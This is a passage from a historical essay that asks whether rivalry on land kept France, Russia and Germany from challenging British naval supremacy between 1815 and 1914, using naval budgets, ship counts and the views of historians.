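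None of these losses came from a decision to spend on the army instead. Britain also let its fleet shrink, from 214 ships of the line built or building at the start of 1815 to 82 in 1830, though the later count may leave out unfinished ships. Britain had no land frontier in Europe to defend, so debt was enough to cause a large cut.

In 1820 the French navy minister, Baron Portal, planned a fleet of 40 ships of the line and 50 frigates. He calculated that France could build it in ten years for 65 million francs a year. The navy spent 44 million that year, and its ordinary budget reached 65 million only in 1830. Even fully funded, the fleet would not have challenged Britain's supremacy. According to Shipscribe, Portal wanted a battle fleet that could serve as the core of an anti-British coalition and keep France the undisputed second naval power. He chose many frigates because Britain would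 struggle to defend its trade and colonies everywhere.

French naval spending then fell sharply twice, each time after a revolution. The revolution of 1830 made Louis Philippe king, and his backers blamed high government spending for economic distress and disorder. Naval spending dropped by a third, from 83 million francs in 1830 to 55 million in 1834, although the 1830 figure includes the expedition that captured Algiers. After the revolution of 1848, naval spending dropped by more than a third, from 127 million francs in 1847 to 81 million in 1851. A programme adopted in 1846 had promised the navy about 13 million extra francs a year. The 1849 budget provided 2.7 million of this, and later budgets provided none of it.

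In the crisis of 1840, France faced the German armies on the Rhine and the British fleet in the Mediterranean. Its naval spending rose by 61 percent between 1839 and 1841. The increase is only weak evidence against the thesis, because France needed ships to oppose Britain as well as soldiers. But the immediate obstacle to a larger fleet in 1840 was a shortage of sailors. France tried to launch and commission twelve frigates, then suspended the work because it could not man them until its fishing fleet returned from the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, at the end of the year.

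The army may have taken a steady share of French revenue, which would support the thesis but would not show up in these swings. After 1830 and 1848, though, some of those troops were probably there to control French subjects rather than to guard against Prussia or Austria.

The long-run ratio between the fleets also fits poorly with the thesis. Koyama and colleagues find that for much of the period from 1700 to 1850 the British navy was about as strong as the next two combined. France was often at war on land before 1815 and mostly at peace in Europe afterwards. If land wars had been the main reason French fleets were small, the ratio should have moved in France's favour when those wars ended.

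### The ironclad race, 1858–61

Napoleon III, who seized power in December 1851, wanted a modern navy and began converting sailing ships to steam. By the end of 1858 Britain and France each had 29 finished steam ships of the line. A British Treasury committee calculated that Britain would have 50 and France 40 once the yards finished the work already under way. But France would have more steam frigates, 46 to Britain's 34, and it had begun to build ironclads.

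The distraction thesis can explain why this challenge came when it did. Canuel (2018), in *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole*, argues that stability on the continent had temporarily secured France's land borders, which let the emperor attend to his navy. Robert Ross (2018), in *Nationalism, Geopolitics, and Naval Expansionism*, finds that the French naval budget grew by more than 30 percent in six years while the army's budget stagnated.

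France's war with Austria in 1859 complicates this a little, because French naval spending rose by 54 percent that year, by Roberts's figures. Some of the money paid for carrying and supplying the army in Italy and for blockading ports in the Adriatic. But spending stayed above 200 million francs in each of the next three years, by Modelski and Thompson's figures, so the war was not the main reason for the increase. The war is also a weak test of how danger on land affected naval spending, since France attacked with an ally, fought outside its own territory and won within months.

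France ordered its first three seagoing ironclads in March 1858, a fourth in September, and two larger ones in June 1859. In 1860 it adopted a plan for forty ironclads and twenty floating batteries (armoured gun platforms for use near the coast), and ordered ten ironclads and nine batteries. According to Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, this was as much as French resources could handle.

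Lambert thinks Napoleon meant these ships to frighten Britain, not to fight it. He wanted British support for a new map of Europe, in which France would gain Savoy, much of Belgium and the Rhineland. The early ironclads suited this purpose because they could attack the British dockyards, whose forts had guns too weak to damage armour. The fleet therefore served French aims on land, so the emperor was not simply choosing the sea over the continent.

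Ross puts more weight on prestige. About two thirds of French trade in 1858 was with Belgium, Germany, Italy and Spain, so France had little need for a navy to protect it. An ironclad fleet won the emperor glory at home, and he took a personal interest in its design. Oh reports that C. I. Hamilton, a historian of the Anglo-French rivalry, also considers the emperor's commitment the most important cause of French success. Both explanations are a problem for the view that rivals had little reason to challenge Britain at sea, since France built the ships despite having little commercial reason to do so.

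Since 1817 Britain had aimed in practice at a fleet equal to the next two largest combined, so it had to respond to the French ironclads. Lambert argues that Britain deliberately let France take the lead in ironclads because it had far more shipyards and could catch up once it knew what to build. Britain ordered *Warrior* in May 1859, and between October 1860 and August 1861 it raised its planned number of ironclads from four to fifteen. During that period, in February 1861, the naval attaché in Paris confirmed the ten new French ironclads and a special credit of 100 million francs to pay for them.

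Britain's industrial advantage was clearest in shipbuilding. The French mostly put armour on wooden hulls, which needed little iron and no new equipment in the yards. But wood rotted quickly behind the plates and carried their weight less well than iron. Lord Clarence Paget, who spoke for the Admiralty in the Commons, pointed out in December 1860 that Britain's merchant yards could build iron hulls in almost any numbers. The royal dockyards could not yet do so without new plant. The Admiralty could use the merchant yards as well as its own, while France had no comparable reserve.

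Britain could also find the money, and Parliament approved it. Naval spending rose from £9.2 million in 1858 to £13.3 million in 1860. In 1859 William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, raised income tax from five pence in the pound to nine to cover a £5 million deficit caused by higher defence spending. The government also borrowed to fortify the dockyards. Lambert believes that Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, never considered the ironclads a serious threat and used the public alarm to get these measures through. But Oh, who quotes Palmerston's letters, finds him increasingly uneasy about French strength in July 1861.

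In 1862 France had five first-class ironclads and Britain had four. By 1864, according to StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, Britain had eleven ironclads in service and France still had five. France did not finish the ironclads it had ordered in 1860 until 1865–67.

Modelski and Thompson's index of naval strength shows the same pattern, but with a larger swing in the middle of the period. In the index, Britain and France were almost level in 1862, each with 40 percent of the leading navies' combined strength, but by 1864 Britain led by 49 percent to 27. Oh treats 1862 as near parity. However, the index also shows Britain's share falling from 57 to 40 percent in a single year, when Britain had lost no battle and was building ships quickly. The drop probably occurs because the compilers stopped counting wooden ships at that point, so the index may exaggerate how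 close France came.

In December 1861 Napoleon gave up the power to raise extra funds without consulting the legislature, which Lambert regards as the effective end of the race. French naval spending fell from 219 million francs in 1862 to 138 million in 1863. Prussia had not yet fought Denmark or Austria, so no new danger on land forced this cut. France abandoned the race because the fleet was expensive and had failed to change British policy.

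Of all the episodes before 1870, this one is the strongest evidence against the claim that Britain needed its rivals to be distracted on land. France had a quiet frontier and a ruler who favoured his navy over his army, and it still lost. But France also kept paying for a large army, and Lambert notes that it had to expect the German powers to take advantage of any war with Britain. Land rivalry may have made the French fleet harder to use even when it did not stop France from building it.

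### Prussia's victories

Prussia's defeat of Austria in the summer of 1866 gave France a more dangerous neighbour within weeks. By Modelski and Thompson's figures, French naval spending fell by 19 percent in three years, from 192 million francs in 1865 to 179 million in 1866, 160 million in 1867 and 156 million in 1868. The thesis predicts such a fall, but France was also ending an expensive expedition to Mexico, which its navy had to supply, and it had already scaled down its building programme in 1863 and 1865. The Prussian victory may have contributed to the fall, but these figures cannot show how much.

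The war of 1870–71 had a clearer effect. France began it with 34 ironclads against five German ones fit for the open sea, but this superiority was of almost no use. The German ships stayed in port, where mines and coastal guns made an attack too risky. A landing on the Baltic coast required Danish help, which never came. After the defeat at Sedan, the French government ordered the fleet back to Cherbourg to unload its heavy guns for the defence of Paris.

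In 1872 France cut its naval budget by 30 percent, from 210 million to 146 million francs. The navy minister, Admiral Louis Pothuau, lamented that "all our efforts must be concentrated on land" and asked what good a navy would be to France now. Navy ministers seldom argue against naval spending, so his words are good evidence that the German threat had made the fleet a lower priority. But the war had damaged the navy's reputation as well as its budget, and even a government with plenty of money might have hesitated to build ships that could not stop a German invasion.

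France also had to pay Germany a war indemnity, and the government put this first because German troops would stay until it was paid. The army's needs were therefore only one of several causes of the 1872 cut, but all of them followed from defeat by a neighbour on land and had little to do with Britain. According to Oh, France then kept pace with Germany in army spending and manpower for most of the rest of the century.

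Pothuau still planned a fleet of 215 ships, including 26 ironclad battleships and 34 cruisers. This was half the size of the navy Napoleon III had wanted, and Canuel says later governments carried out the plan haphazardly. The distraction thesis has its best support in these years, because danger on land had risen suddenly, the navy lost almost a third of its budget, and its own minister said the army had to come first.

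### The French revival and its limits

By Beeler's figures, French naval spending had recovered to about 182 million francs by 1880 and reached about 223 million in 1883, more than before the war. During the 1880s France had between 62 and 83 percent as many first-class ironclads as Britain. Germany still held Alsace, and Italy joined the German-Austrian alliance in 1882. France was thus building up its fleet while its position on land was, if anything, getting worse.

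This is consistent with the thesis if French revenue had grown enough to pay for both services. But France's continental rivals also gave it reasons to build ships, because Italy and Germany were acquiring modern fleets. Étienne Lamy, a republican deputy who reported on the navy for the parliamentary budget committee, wanted France to be able to match any two continental navies. A hostile neighbour with a coast can therefore increase a country's naval spending as well as its army spending. The simple view that army spending displaces naval spending omits this effect.

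The revival was over by the late 1880s. By Beeler's figures, French naval spending fell from £9.3 million in 1886 to £7.8 million in 1888. The army does not seem to have taken the money, because its ordinary budget also fell, from about 607 million francs in 1882 to between 550 and 567 million in 1888–91. Total government spending fell by 13 percent between 1883 and 1888, during a long depression, which suggests that the whole budget was under pressure.

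New ideas about naval war also reduced the demand for battleships. Officers of the Jeune École, or "Young School", thought that torpedo boats had made the battleship obsolete and that cruisers could ruin Britain by attacking its merchant ships. One of the school's leaders, Admiral Théophile Aube, became navy minister in January 1886 and immediately stopped work on four battleships. France had built about 50 good-sized torpedo boats by 1884, when Britain had 19. Counting only battleships therefore understates France's naval effort in the 1880s.

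The German threat still influenced these choices somewhat. Aube accepted that France had to rebuild its army to secure its land borders, and his cheaper kind of navy suited that need. In 1885 nationalists who wanted France to concentrate its military effort in Europe helped bring down the prime minister, Jules Ferry, who had promoted colonial expansion. Voters and deputies could turn against overseas ventures because of Germany even while the army's budget was falling. The Franco-Russian alliance of the early 1890s later eased the problem by giving France the prospect of Russian naval support.

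### Russia's changing fleet

In 1830 Russia had a very large army and 47 ships of the line, more than France had afloat. A continental power could therefore maintain a large wooden fleet alongside a large army.

On Modelski and Thompson's index, Russia had 15 percent of the strength of the leading navies in 1856, about 5 percent in 1862 and 15 percent again in 1870. The Crimean War explains much of the fall, since it left Russia short of money, made its wooden sailing fleet look obsolete and ended with a ban on warships in the Black Sea. The recovery came in the same years as Prussia's victories, when, according to the thesis, Russia should have spent more on its army and less on its navy. But Prussia was then friendly to Russia, so its victories may not have alarmed the Russian government much.

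Russia also put money into sea denial. By the early 1880s it had 115 torpedo boats, most of them bought in 1877 during its war with the Ottoman Empire. These boats do not show whether the army left Russia too poor for battleships, and for Russia the thesis remains plausible but largely untested.

### Wealth, industry and credit

The main alternative explanation is that Britain was richer and better at building ships. *Economic Power, Technological Advantage, and Imperial Strength* (2006) argues that between 1860 and 1890 Britain secured its interests on "low and falling defence estimates" through a coherent strategy rather than luck. British naval spending fits that description in the first decade, falling from £13.3 million in 1860 to £9 million in 1870. But by 1890 it had risen to £15.6 million, so whatever advantages Britain had no longer made supremacy cheap.

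Britain's economic lead over France grew throughout this period. According to the figures Oh uses, Britain's gross national product (GNP) was only 6 percent larger than France's in 1850, but 20 percent larger in 1860, 36 percent in 1880 and 49 percent in 1890. Ross puts the gap at about 40 percent as early as 1860, so the size of Britain's lead during the ironclad race is uncertain, though it was clearly ahead. France could borrow to make up some of the difference. Its national debt rose from 20.4 billion francs in 1880 to 25.1 billion in 1891, but it was still cutting total spending for most of that time.

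In 1882 France spent a slightly larger share of its national income on its navy than Britain did. French GNP was a little under three quarters of Britain's, while French naval spending, by Beeler's figures, was 78 percent of Britain's. France was also paying for an army that cost £24 million. On this comparison, the French fleet was smaller because France was poorer, and army spending had not held it back at all.

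Defence budgets suggest that army spending did hold back the French fleet. In 1882 France spent about £33 million on its army and navy together, and Britain spent about £25 million. The navy received 27 percent of the French total and 41 percent of the British total. If France had divided its money in the same proportions as Britain, its navy would have had more than £13 million, against Britain's £10 million.

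These calculations rest on different assumptions about what France would have done with the money if it had needed fewer soldiers. The comparison of incomes assumes that a safer France would have spent on its navy much as Britain did and left the savings with taxpayers. The comparison of defence budgets assumes that all the money saved on the army would have stayed in the defence budget, and that much of it would have gone to the fleet. The years after 1858 suggest something in between. The navy gained when the frontier was quiet, but it had the support of an unusually enthusiastic emperor, and his legislature soon acquired more control over the money. The republican governments of the 1880s were less attached to battleships, and some of their supporters wanted to reduce overall spending.

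Britain would also have responded to higher French naval spending. Between 1882 and 1890 it raised its annual naval spending by more than £5 million, while its total government spending rose only from £87 million to £93 million. It could probably have made the same effort against a French navy that spent £13 million a year, and it had more shipyards and a larger economy to sustain that effort. The German threat after 1870 therefore probably reduced what Britain had to pay for supremacy over France, but it is much less likely that Britain would have lost that supremacy without the threat.

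## Did Germany's attempt to pay for both an army and a fleet end British supremacy?

According to the distraction thesis, British supremacy ended when a continental power could pay for both an army and a great fleet. Germany is the test case because, from 1898, it built the second-largest navy in Europe while maintaining the kind of army that had beaten Austria and France.

British supremacy had only partly ended by August 1914. Britain still had a clear lead in capital ships, and Germany had begun to put its army first again in 1912. But Britain could no longer stay out of a land war in Europe, and it relied on other countries to help protect its interests in distant seas.

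### Why Germany could try

For a quarter-century after unification, German governments behaved much as the thesis predicts. Generals ran the navy until Wilhelm II came to the throne in 1888. One of them, Albrecht von Stosch, wrote in 1883 that naval battles alone seldom decide the fate of states, and that Germany's wars would depend on its army for the foreseeable future. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, helped delay a canal between the Baltic and the North Sea for years. He argued that a second fleet would be cheaper, and he did not want to spare troops to defend the canal. In 1889–90 the navy cost only about £2.75 million.

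Industrial growth made a larger navy affordable. Between 1898 and 1914 German industrial output rose by about 85 percent, compared with 40 percent in Britain, which brought the two countries roughly level. By 1914 Germany was making 17 million tons of steel a year, more than twice as much as Britain. In the late 1860s the North German navy had bought nearly all its new ironclads abroad. In 1907 the Weser yard in Bremen, which had built nothing larger than cruisers for the navy, took an order for a battleship and delivered it on time. Britain still had the stronger shipbuilding industry, but German yards could now build a battle fleet.

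Germany already had its army, and for some years its cost rose little. According to War Office figures in Hansard, German army spending rose from £30.4 million in 1898 to £31.9 million in 1904, while Russia's rose from £33.2 million to £40.1 million. The Prussian war ministry was reluctant to expand the army quickly because it did not want too many middle-class officers or too many conscripts from the socialist cities. Germany could therefore spend its growing revenue on ships without cutting the army's budget.

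Germany was not obviously safer on land when it decided to build a fleet. France and Russia were allies, and Hansard puts their combined army spending in 1900 at £66 million, against £50 million for Germany and Austria. The gap was still large after adding about £5 million for German pensions, which the second total omits. Russia was focused mainly on East Asia, so the alliance was probably less threatening than these totals suggest. But Russia's defeat by Japan, which did make Germany safer, came about five years after the second Navy Law. That decision therefore owes more to German wealth than to any sudden fall in danger. Russia's weakness after the defeat may help explain why Germany could speed up its shipbuilding in 1906 and 1908.

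### The Navy Laws and the risk theory

Wilhelm had wanted a bigger navy since the start of his reign, but the Reichstag, the elected parliament, kept refusing him the money. In 1895 it paid for four of the 36 cruisers he requested. Alfred von Tirpitz, who took over the Naval Office in 1897, got round this by asking parliament to fix the size of the fleet by law. The Navy Law of 1898 set it at 19 battleships, 12 of them already built or under construction. During the South African War, Britain's seizure of a German steamer angered the German public, and in June 1900 a second law doubled the number to 38.

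The laws also fixed the age at which a new ship would replace an old one, so building would continue after the fleet reached full strength. A battleship's legal life was 25 years until an amendment of 1908 cut it to 20. By then the laws provided for 38 battleships and 20 large cruisers, a total of 58 capital ships. Replacing them every 20 years meant starting almost three ships a year indefinitely. Deputies still voted on the money annually, but to refuse a ship they now had to go against a law the Reichstag itself had passed.

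The official case for the 1900 law, which became known as the risk theory, was that Germany needed a battle fleet so strong that even the greatest sea power would endanger its position in the world by fighting it. The enemy might win the battle, but it would lose too many ships to protect its other interests. In line with this theory, Tirpitz did not plan to match the British navy ship for ship.

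Officials were franker in an internal draft, the Imperial Naval Office's *The “Risk Fleet”* (1900), which named England as the opponent. They ruled out an attack on British trade because cruisers need fortified bases, and Germany could never catch up with England's. England's other weakness was that it had no army to defend it if it lost its home fleet. The small army that saved Britain so much money therefore also made a rival battle fleet dangerous. The draft put the German battle fleet at a third of England's strength under the 1898 law and two thirds under the new one.

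By Lanchester's square law, a fleet two thirds the size of its opponent's, such as 20 ships against 30 equal ones, has less than half the fighting strength. Germany's Naval Office hoped to make up the difference with better training and by keeping two thirds of its battle fleet in service, twice the British proportion.

It also had an answer to the objection that England would build more ships. The argument was that by 1920 England would have to replace ships amounting to nearly three times the whole German fleet under the 1898 law, so it could not expand as fast, and that it had trouble finding sailors. The point about replacements was sound, since a larger fleet costs more to keep up to date, but that cost could hold Britain back only if Parliament refused to raise the naval budget.

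Historians differ over what Tirpitz meant to do with the fleet. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, describes it as a deterrent that was also meant to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world empire. Epkenhans (2004) argues that the risk theory barely disguised an offensive aim. He writes that most contemporaries understood that Germany was only postponing a conflict it thought unavoidable, because it was still powerless at sea. British planners could hardly have told these purposes apart, because a fleet strong enough to deter Britain in the North Sea could also threaten it there.

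On either reading, the plan depended on Britain being the distracted power. The Naval Office assumed that Britain could not concentrate all its ships against Germany, and that if battle weakened it, it would have to fear France and Russia. Tirpitz was in effect applying the distraction thesis to Britain, with rivals overseas in place of enemies on land. Britain then allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These agreements allowed it to concentrate its fleet in home waters and left fewer powers waiting to exploit its losses. The risk theory had therefore lost much of its force before Germany ran short of money.

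### What the two countries spent

The table gives spending in millions of pounds for financial years beginning in April. The army figures come from Hansard and stop at 1904. British naval totals for 1898–1900 come from the economist John Hobson. The later totals are somewhat higher because they include works paid for with loans. Figures for spending on new warships and their guns up to 1910 come from Hansard (1911).

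| Year | German army | German navy | British navy | German new warships | British new warships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 30.4 | – | 24.1 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| 1899 | 32.2 | – | 26.0 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| 1900 | 33.4 | – | 29.5 | 3.4 | 10.0 |
| 1901 | 34.0 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| 1902 | 32.7 | 10.0 | 35.2 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| 1903 | 31.9 | 10.4 | 40.0 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| 1904 | 31.9 | 10.1 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
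| 1905 | – | 11.3 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| 1906 | – | 12.0 | 34.6 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| 1907 | – | 14.2 | 32.7 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| 1908 | – | 16.5 | 33.5 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| 1909 | – | 20.1 | 36.1 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| 1910 | – | 20.8 | 41.1 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| 1911 | – | 22.0 | 43.1 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| 1912 | – | 22.6 | 45.6 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| 1913 | – | 22.9 | 47.0 | 10.9 | 16.1 |

The two naval totals do not cover exactly the same things. Hansard (1912) records Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, explaining that the British estimates for 1911–12 included £3.8 million for items such as pensions and the coastguard, which the German navy did not pay for. The German estimates included £0.5 million for items with no British equivalent. The gap was therefore a few million pounds narrower than it looks.

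Between 1901 and 1913 Britain spent about two and a half times as much on its navy as Germany did, but only 1.6 times as much on new warships. In 1908 and 1909 German spending on new ships was more than 90 percent of Britain's. Germany could do this on a much smaller total budget because it had fewer ships to man and maintain. Britain had also cut its naval spending by a fifth between 1904 and 1907, and did not clearly pass the 1904 level again until 1911.

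The number of ships begun each year shows a similar pattern. In 1908–09 Germany started four capital ships and Britain started two. After a noisy public campaign, Britain started eight in 1909–10. From 1905–06 to 1913–14 Britain began 39 capital ships and Germany began 26, exactly the two-thirds ratio Tirpitz had wanted, although Australia, New Zealand and the Malay States paid for three more on the British side. Germany came close to its target in new building, but Britain still did not offer the concessions the fleet was supposed to win.

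Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers when war broke out in August 1914. Counts for Germany range from 17 to 22, and the higher figure probably includes ships that were not quite ready. Britain therefore led by 1.7 to 1 on the lower count and 1.3 to 1 on the higher. Under the square law, those ratios become nearly 3 to 1 and about 1.7 to 1. The British navy was more than twice as large by total tonnage.

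According to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*, Britain aimed to keep its fleet at least 60 percent larger than Germany's. It met that standard in August 1914 only if the lower count of the German fleet is right. This was a retreat from the two-power standard, since it measured Britain against only one rival. Germany seems to have accepted a similar standard. A speaker in the Commons in March 1913 said that the German Admiralty had "in so many words" accepted Churchill's view of the two navies' relative strength (Hansard, 1913).

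The Naval Office was partly right about sailors. The Spectator reported in 1913 that Churchill admitted the navy was short of men, which he blamed on the larger number of ships it now kept in commission. But Germany relied on many conscripts to crew its growing navy, whose strength German History in Documents and Images' *Strength of the German Army (1890–1914)* puts at 28,326 men in 1900 and 57,374 in 1910. In 1912 the German government told the Reichstag that almost a third of every crew in the battle fleet left each autumn and that most of the replacements came from inland. This left the fleet less ready for war for a long time afterwards. Churchill claimed that the average British sailor had at least twice as much service and training as men in any other navy. He was defending his naval estimates, but long-service crews were a real advantage that ship counts don't measure.

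### Taxes and the return to the army

The fleet strained German finances long before 1914. The change to dreadnoughts helped push the naval budget from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909. The national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. From 1901 to 1913, Germany borrowed more than a fifth of what it spent on the navy.

Germans were rich enough to pay more, but the imperial government had trouble taxing them. It relied mainly on customs duties, taxes on goods and loans, while Prussia, Bavaria and the other member states kept income and property taxes for themselves. If the fleet cost more than a set amount and ordinary revenue fell short, the Navy Laws also barred the government from covering the difference by raising taxes on goods that ordinary people consumed. Deputies had agreed to a fleet but blocked one of the few ways of paying for it, which left borrowing as the easiest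 option.

In 1909 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, tried to extend the inheritance tax. Conservatives and the Catholic Centre Party defeated him, and he resigned in July. By then he doubted that Germany could afford both its army and the second-largest navy in Europe.

Britain had its own constitutional crisis over money that year. The chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, proposed higher taxes on the wealthy to pay for battleships and social reform. The House of Lords rejected his budget, which passed in April 1910 only after the government had fought an election. Naval spending rose by 44 percent between 1907 and 1913. Parliament's power to tax incomes directly probably helped the navy more than any difference in national wealth between Britain and Germany.

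Germany then faced danger on land again. Russia was rebuilding its army, Germany came close to war with France over Morocco in 1911, and in 1912 the Balkan states defeated the Ottoman Empire, which worried Germany's ally Austria. The army bill of 1912 added about 29,000 men to Germany's peacetime strength. The bill of 1913 added about 136,000 officers and men, the largest increase since unification. To pay for the 1913 increase, the Reichstag approved a one-time levy on property and high incomes. It was meant to raise about a billion marks, or £49 million, enough to pay for more than four years of warship building at the 1913 rate.

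The navy's budget levelled off, rising by less than £1 million between 1911 and 1913. The estimate for 1914–15 was £23.4 million (Hansard, 1914). In 1904 the navy had cost about a third as much as the army. That proportion rose to a little over half by 1911 and fell back to about a third by 1913. This pattern fits the thesis, since the navy's share grew while the generals' demands were modest and shrank when the frontier became dangerous.

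Two facts complicate this evidence. Germany started four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911 and only two in 1912, but the Navy Law as amended in 1908 had already scheduled that drop, and the naval amendment of 1912 added three battleships to the programme. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted to restrain Tirpitz because he hoped for an agreement with Britain, and he could use a larger army as an argument against a larger fleet.

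The levy of 1913 also shows that Germany had money which the navy had not been able to get. The Social Democrats opposed the army bill but voted for the tax because it fell on the rich, while many conservatives put up with the tax for the sake of the army. The same majority would probably not have formed for battleships. Germany's economy might have supported a considerably larger fleet, but its politicians would pay that sort of money only for safety on land. This is evidence for the distraction thesis, provided that "could not afford" refers to what parliament would vote for rather than what the country earned.

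By 1912 the fleet was also failing to give Germany leverage over Britain. When the British war minister, Lord Haldane, visited Berlin that year, Bethmann offered to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. The British government refused because it already had that superiority and saw nothing to gain. In March 1913, according to The Spectator, Churchill told the Commons that Britain could never let another navy come close enough to restrict its political freedom.

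### The dispute over British decline

Kennedy, who blamed British decline mainly on over-extension, did not think the German fleet was close to beating Britain's. According to Hough's review, Kennedy wrote in his 1976 book that the odds against the German navy in 1914 were "overwhelming", and that many experts and the whole British public thought the Royal Navy less open to challenge than at any time in the previous century. Kennedy also argued that sea power was losing importance relative to land power. He wrote that even the admirals admitted the army had to take the lead in fighting Germany.

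Hough thought it absurd to say that sea power was declining in the middle of the greatest naval race the world had seen. Fear of the German navy had preoccupied Britain for more than ten years. Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the Grand Fleet in 1914, worried that the Germans might equal his strength. British yards were losing orders for dreadnoughts to German and American ones. Hough also objected to Kennedy's statement that the German fleet was not anti-British in origin.

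Hough was right on that last point, at least about the fleet that Germany planned from 1900, because the Naval Office's own draft was about how to fight England. He was also right about the public, since people who felt safe would hardly have campaigned for eight battleships in 1909.

The numbers support Kennedy's view of the odds in battle, though "overwhelming" is too strong if Germany really had 22 capital ships. Jellicoe would probably have won, but he still had good reason to worry, because a defeat could have lost Britain the war. He also had to be ready every day, with some of his ships always under repair, while the Germans could choose a day when all of theirs were fit.

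Hough's argument about the naval race is weaker. Countries can spend more on battleships even as battleships become less able to decide a war. Railways let continental armies move and supply themselves without the sea, and the main threat to France in 1914 came by land. Lost export orders are also weak evidence. They show that foreign yards had become competitive, but Britain could still begin eight capital ships in a single year.

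Other historians reject the story of decline. Keith Neilson called reports of it greatly exaggerated and saw Britain as still the leading world power before 1914. Phillips O'Brien argued in 2001 that imperial overstretch does not describe the navy of these years, because Britain had the money and industry to keep its lead. The spending figures mostly support O'Brien. Britain raised its naval budget by £14 million in six years, and Germany gave up trying to close the gap.

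In *Between Empire and Continent*, Andreas Rose disputes a different part of the usual account, the claim that Britain had no choice but to respond to Germany's fleet. Drawing on the naval historians Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, he argues that British naval policy after the South African War had its own causes, including rapid changes in technology and the need to save money. The Admiralty wanted superiority over every modern fleet, especially the French and American ones, and relied more on better and faster ships than on numbers. The two-power standard was largely a way of keeping Parliament happy. Naval experts were also much calmer about the German fleet than newspapers and novelists were.

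The budgets support Rose's argument for the years before 1908. British naval spending reached its first peak in 1904, when Germany was spending a quarter as much, and then fell for three years while German spending grew. A government terrified of the German fleet would not have allowed that. His argument is weaker for the years that followed. Britain went from two new capital ships to eight within a year of Germany's 1908 amendment, and then adopted a standard that referred to Germany alone.

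Neilson's work is hard to reconcile with the view that Britain was under no strain at all. According to Rose, Neilson and Keith Wilson showed that Britain made its agreements with France and Russia chiefly to protect the empire, and that the Russian threat to India left London no real alternative to a settlement with Russia. If so, Britain was short of troops on the Indian frontier, though not of battleships in the North Sea, and it could comfortably afford the strongest navy in the world while still needing its rivals' goodwill in places that ships could not reach.

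### Battleships, distant seas and freedom from a land war

Whether Germany ended British supremacy depends on whether supremacy means Britain's lead in battleships, its strength in distant seas or its freedom from a land war in Europe.

Britain kept its lead in battleships, and in 1914 it still had naval supremacy over Germany in the ordinary sense. Germany had narrowed the lead, most quickly between 1908 and 1911, and forced Britain to spend much more to keep it, but by 1914 the trend favored Britain again. The two governments' published plans for 1914 to 1918 would have added 16 British capital ships and nine German ones. Governments change such plans, and Tirpitz would have asked for more, but he would have needed the money from a Reichstag that had just paid for the army bill.

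It is harder to say whether Germany ended British supremacy in distant seas. To face Germany, Britain brought most of its battleships home from distant stations and relied more on its alliance with Japan, on good relations with the United States, and on the French fleet in the Mediterranean. It could no longer count on being the strongest power in every ocean. Germany was one cause of this, but the growth of the American and Japanese navies would have weakened Britain's position in the Pacific and the Caribbean even without Tirpitz's fleet.

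Germany did not take Britain's place either. It lacked the bases to support a fleet overseas, as the Naval Office had recognised in 1900. British ships also remained mobile. Rose points out that Gibraltar, which became a major station under the new arrangements, was thirty hours' steaming from the North Sea. A fleet there could reinforce home waters or, if Germany posed no immediate threat, go elsewhere. British supremacy in distant seas therefore came to depend on events in Europe and on the goodwill of countries that the navy could once have ignored.

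Britain's freedom from a land war in Europe did end, and the change began before 1914. By late 1912 Britain had accepted responsibility for the French Atlantic coast, and according to Rose, Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told his Russian counterpart of an Anglo-French agreement to send British troops to the continent if Germany and its allies attacked. This was not a binding alliance, and the cabinet could still have refused to fight. But planning for a war beside France had become normal, which Salisbury would have disliked.

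The German fleet had some part in this. It turned British opinion against Germany, and it gave Britain a reason to let France guard the Mediterranean, which made it harder to abandon France later. But if Rose, Neilson and Wilson are right, Britain made the agreements of 1904 and 1907 mainly to make its empire safer, not because of the German fleet.

The German army mattered more than the fleet. In August 1914 it threatened to defeat France, occupy Belgium and leave Germany in control of the coast opposite England. Victory might also have given Germany the money it had failed to raise in taxes for the fleet.

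Britain was free from land war while the continental powers could hold one another in check, and that freedom ended when their ability to do so was in doubt. The distraction thesis is right about what protected Britain but wrong about how the protection failed. It failed before Germany had an army and a fleet strong enough to overcome Britain. In 1913 Germany was spending about three times as much on its army as on its navy. If Germany had had the same army but no battleships, it would have been less hated and the British cabinet might have hesitated longer, but the cabinet would still have had to decide whether to let France fall.

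## What other sea powers and challengers show

If enemies on land kept Britain's rivals weak at sea, such enemies should also have weakened other countries' navies in other centuries. Continental powers should have found it hard to win a lead at sea and harder to keep it, and countries without a strong neighbour should have caught up more easily. This is broadly what happened. But several continental powers led at sea for a time, and one of them lost its lead soon after making peace on land. France also helped to ruin its finances by building ships while it had no war in Europe.

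### Two wars between Britain and France

France fought Britain twice within thirty years, and also fought a land war in Europe only during the first conflict. In the Seven Years' War (1756–63), it fought Prussia and several smaller German states as well as Britain, and lost Canada and most of the important naval battles. After joining the American colonists' war of independence in 1778, it fought Britain at sea on roughly equal terms with Spain's help.

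The table gives fleet sizes in thousands of tons of displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The figures up to 1780 come from Glete (1992), in *The Atlantic Battle Fleets and the Struggle for America. 1720-1790*. Glete thinks counts of ships and guns are often misleading. The Spanish figure for 1760 is his combined total minus his French total. The figures for 1789 come from Wilson (2026), in *The Best-Laid Plans of the British Navy, 1783–1794*.

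| Year | Britain | France | Spain | France and Spain together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 375 | 160 | 130 | 290 |
| 1770 | 350 | – | – | 385 |
| 1780 | 370 | 270 | 200 | 470 |
| 1789 | 473 | 324 | 253 | 577 |

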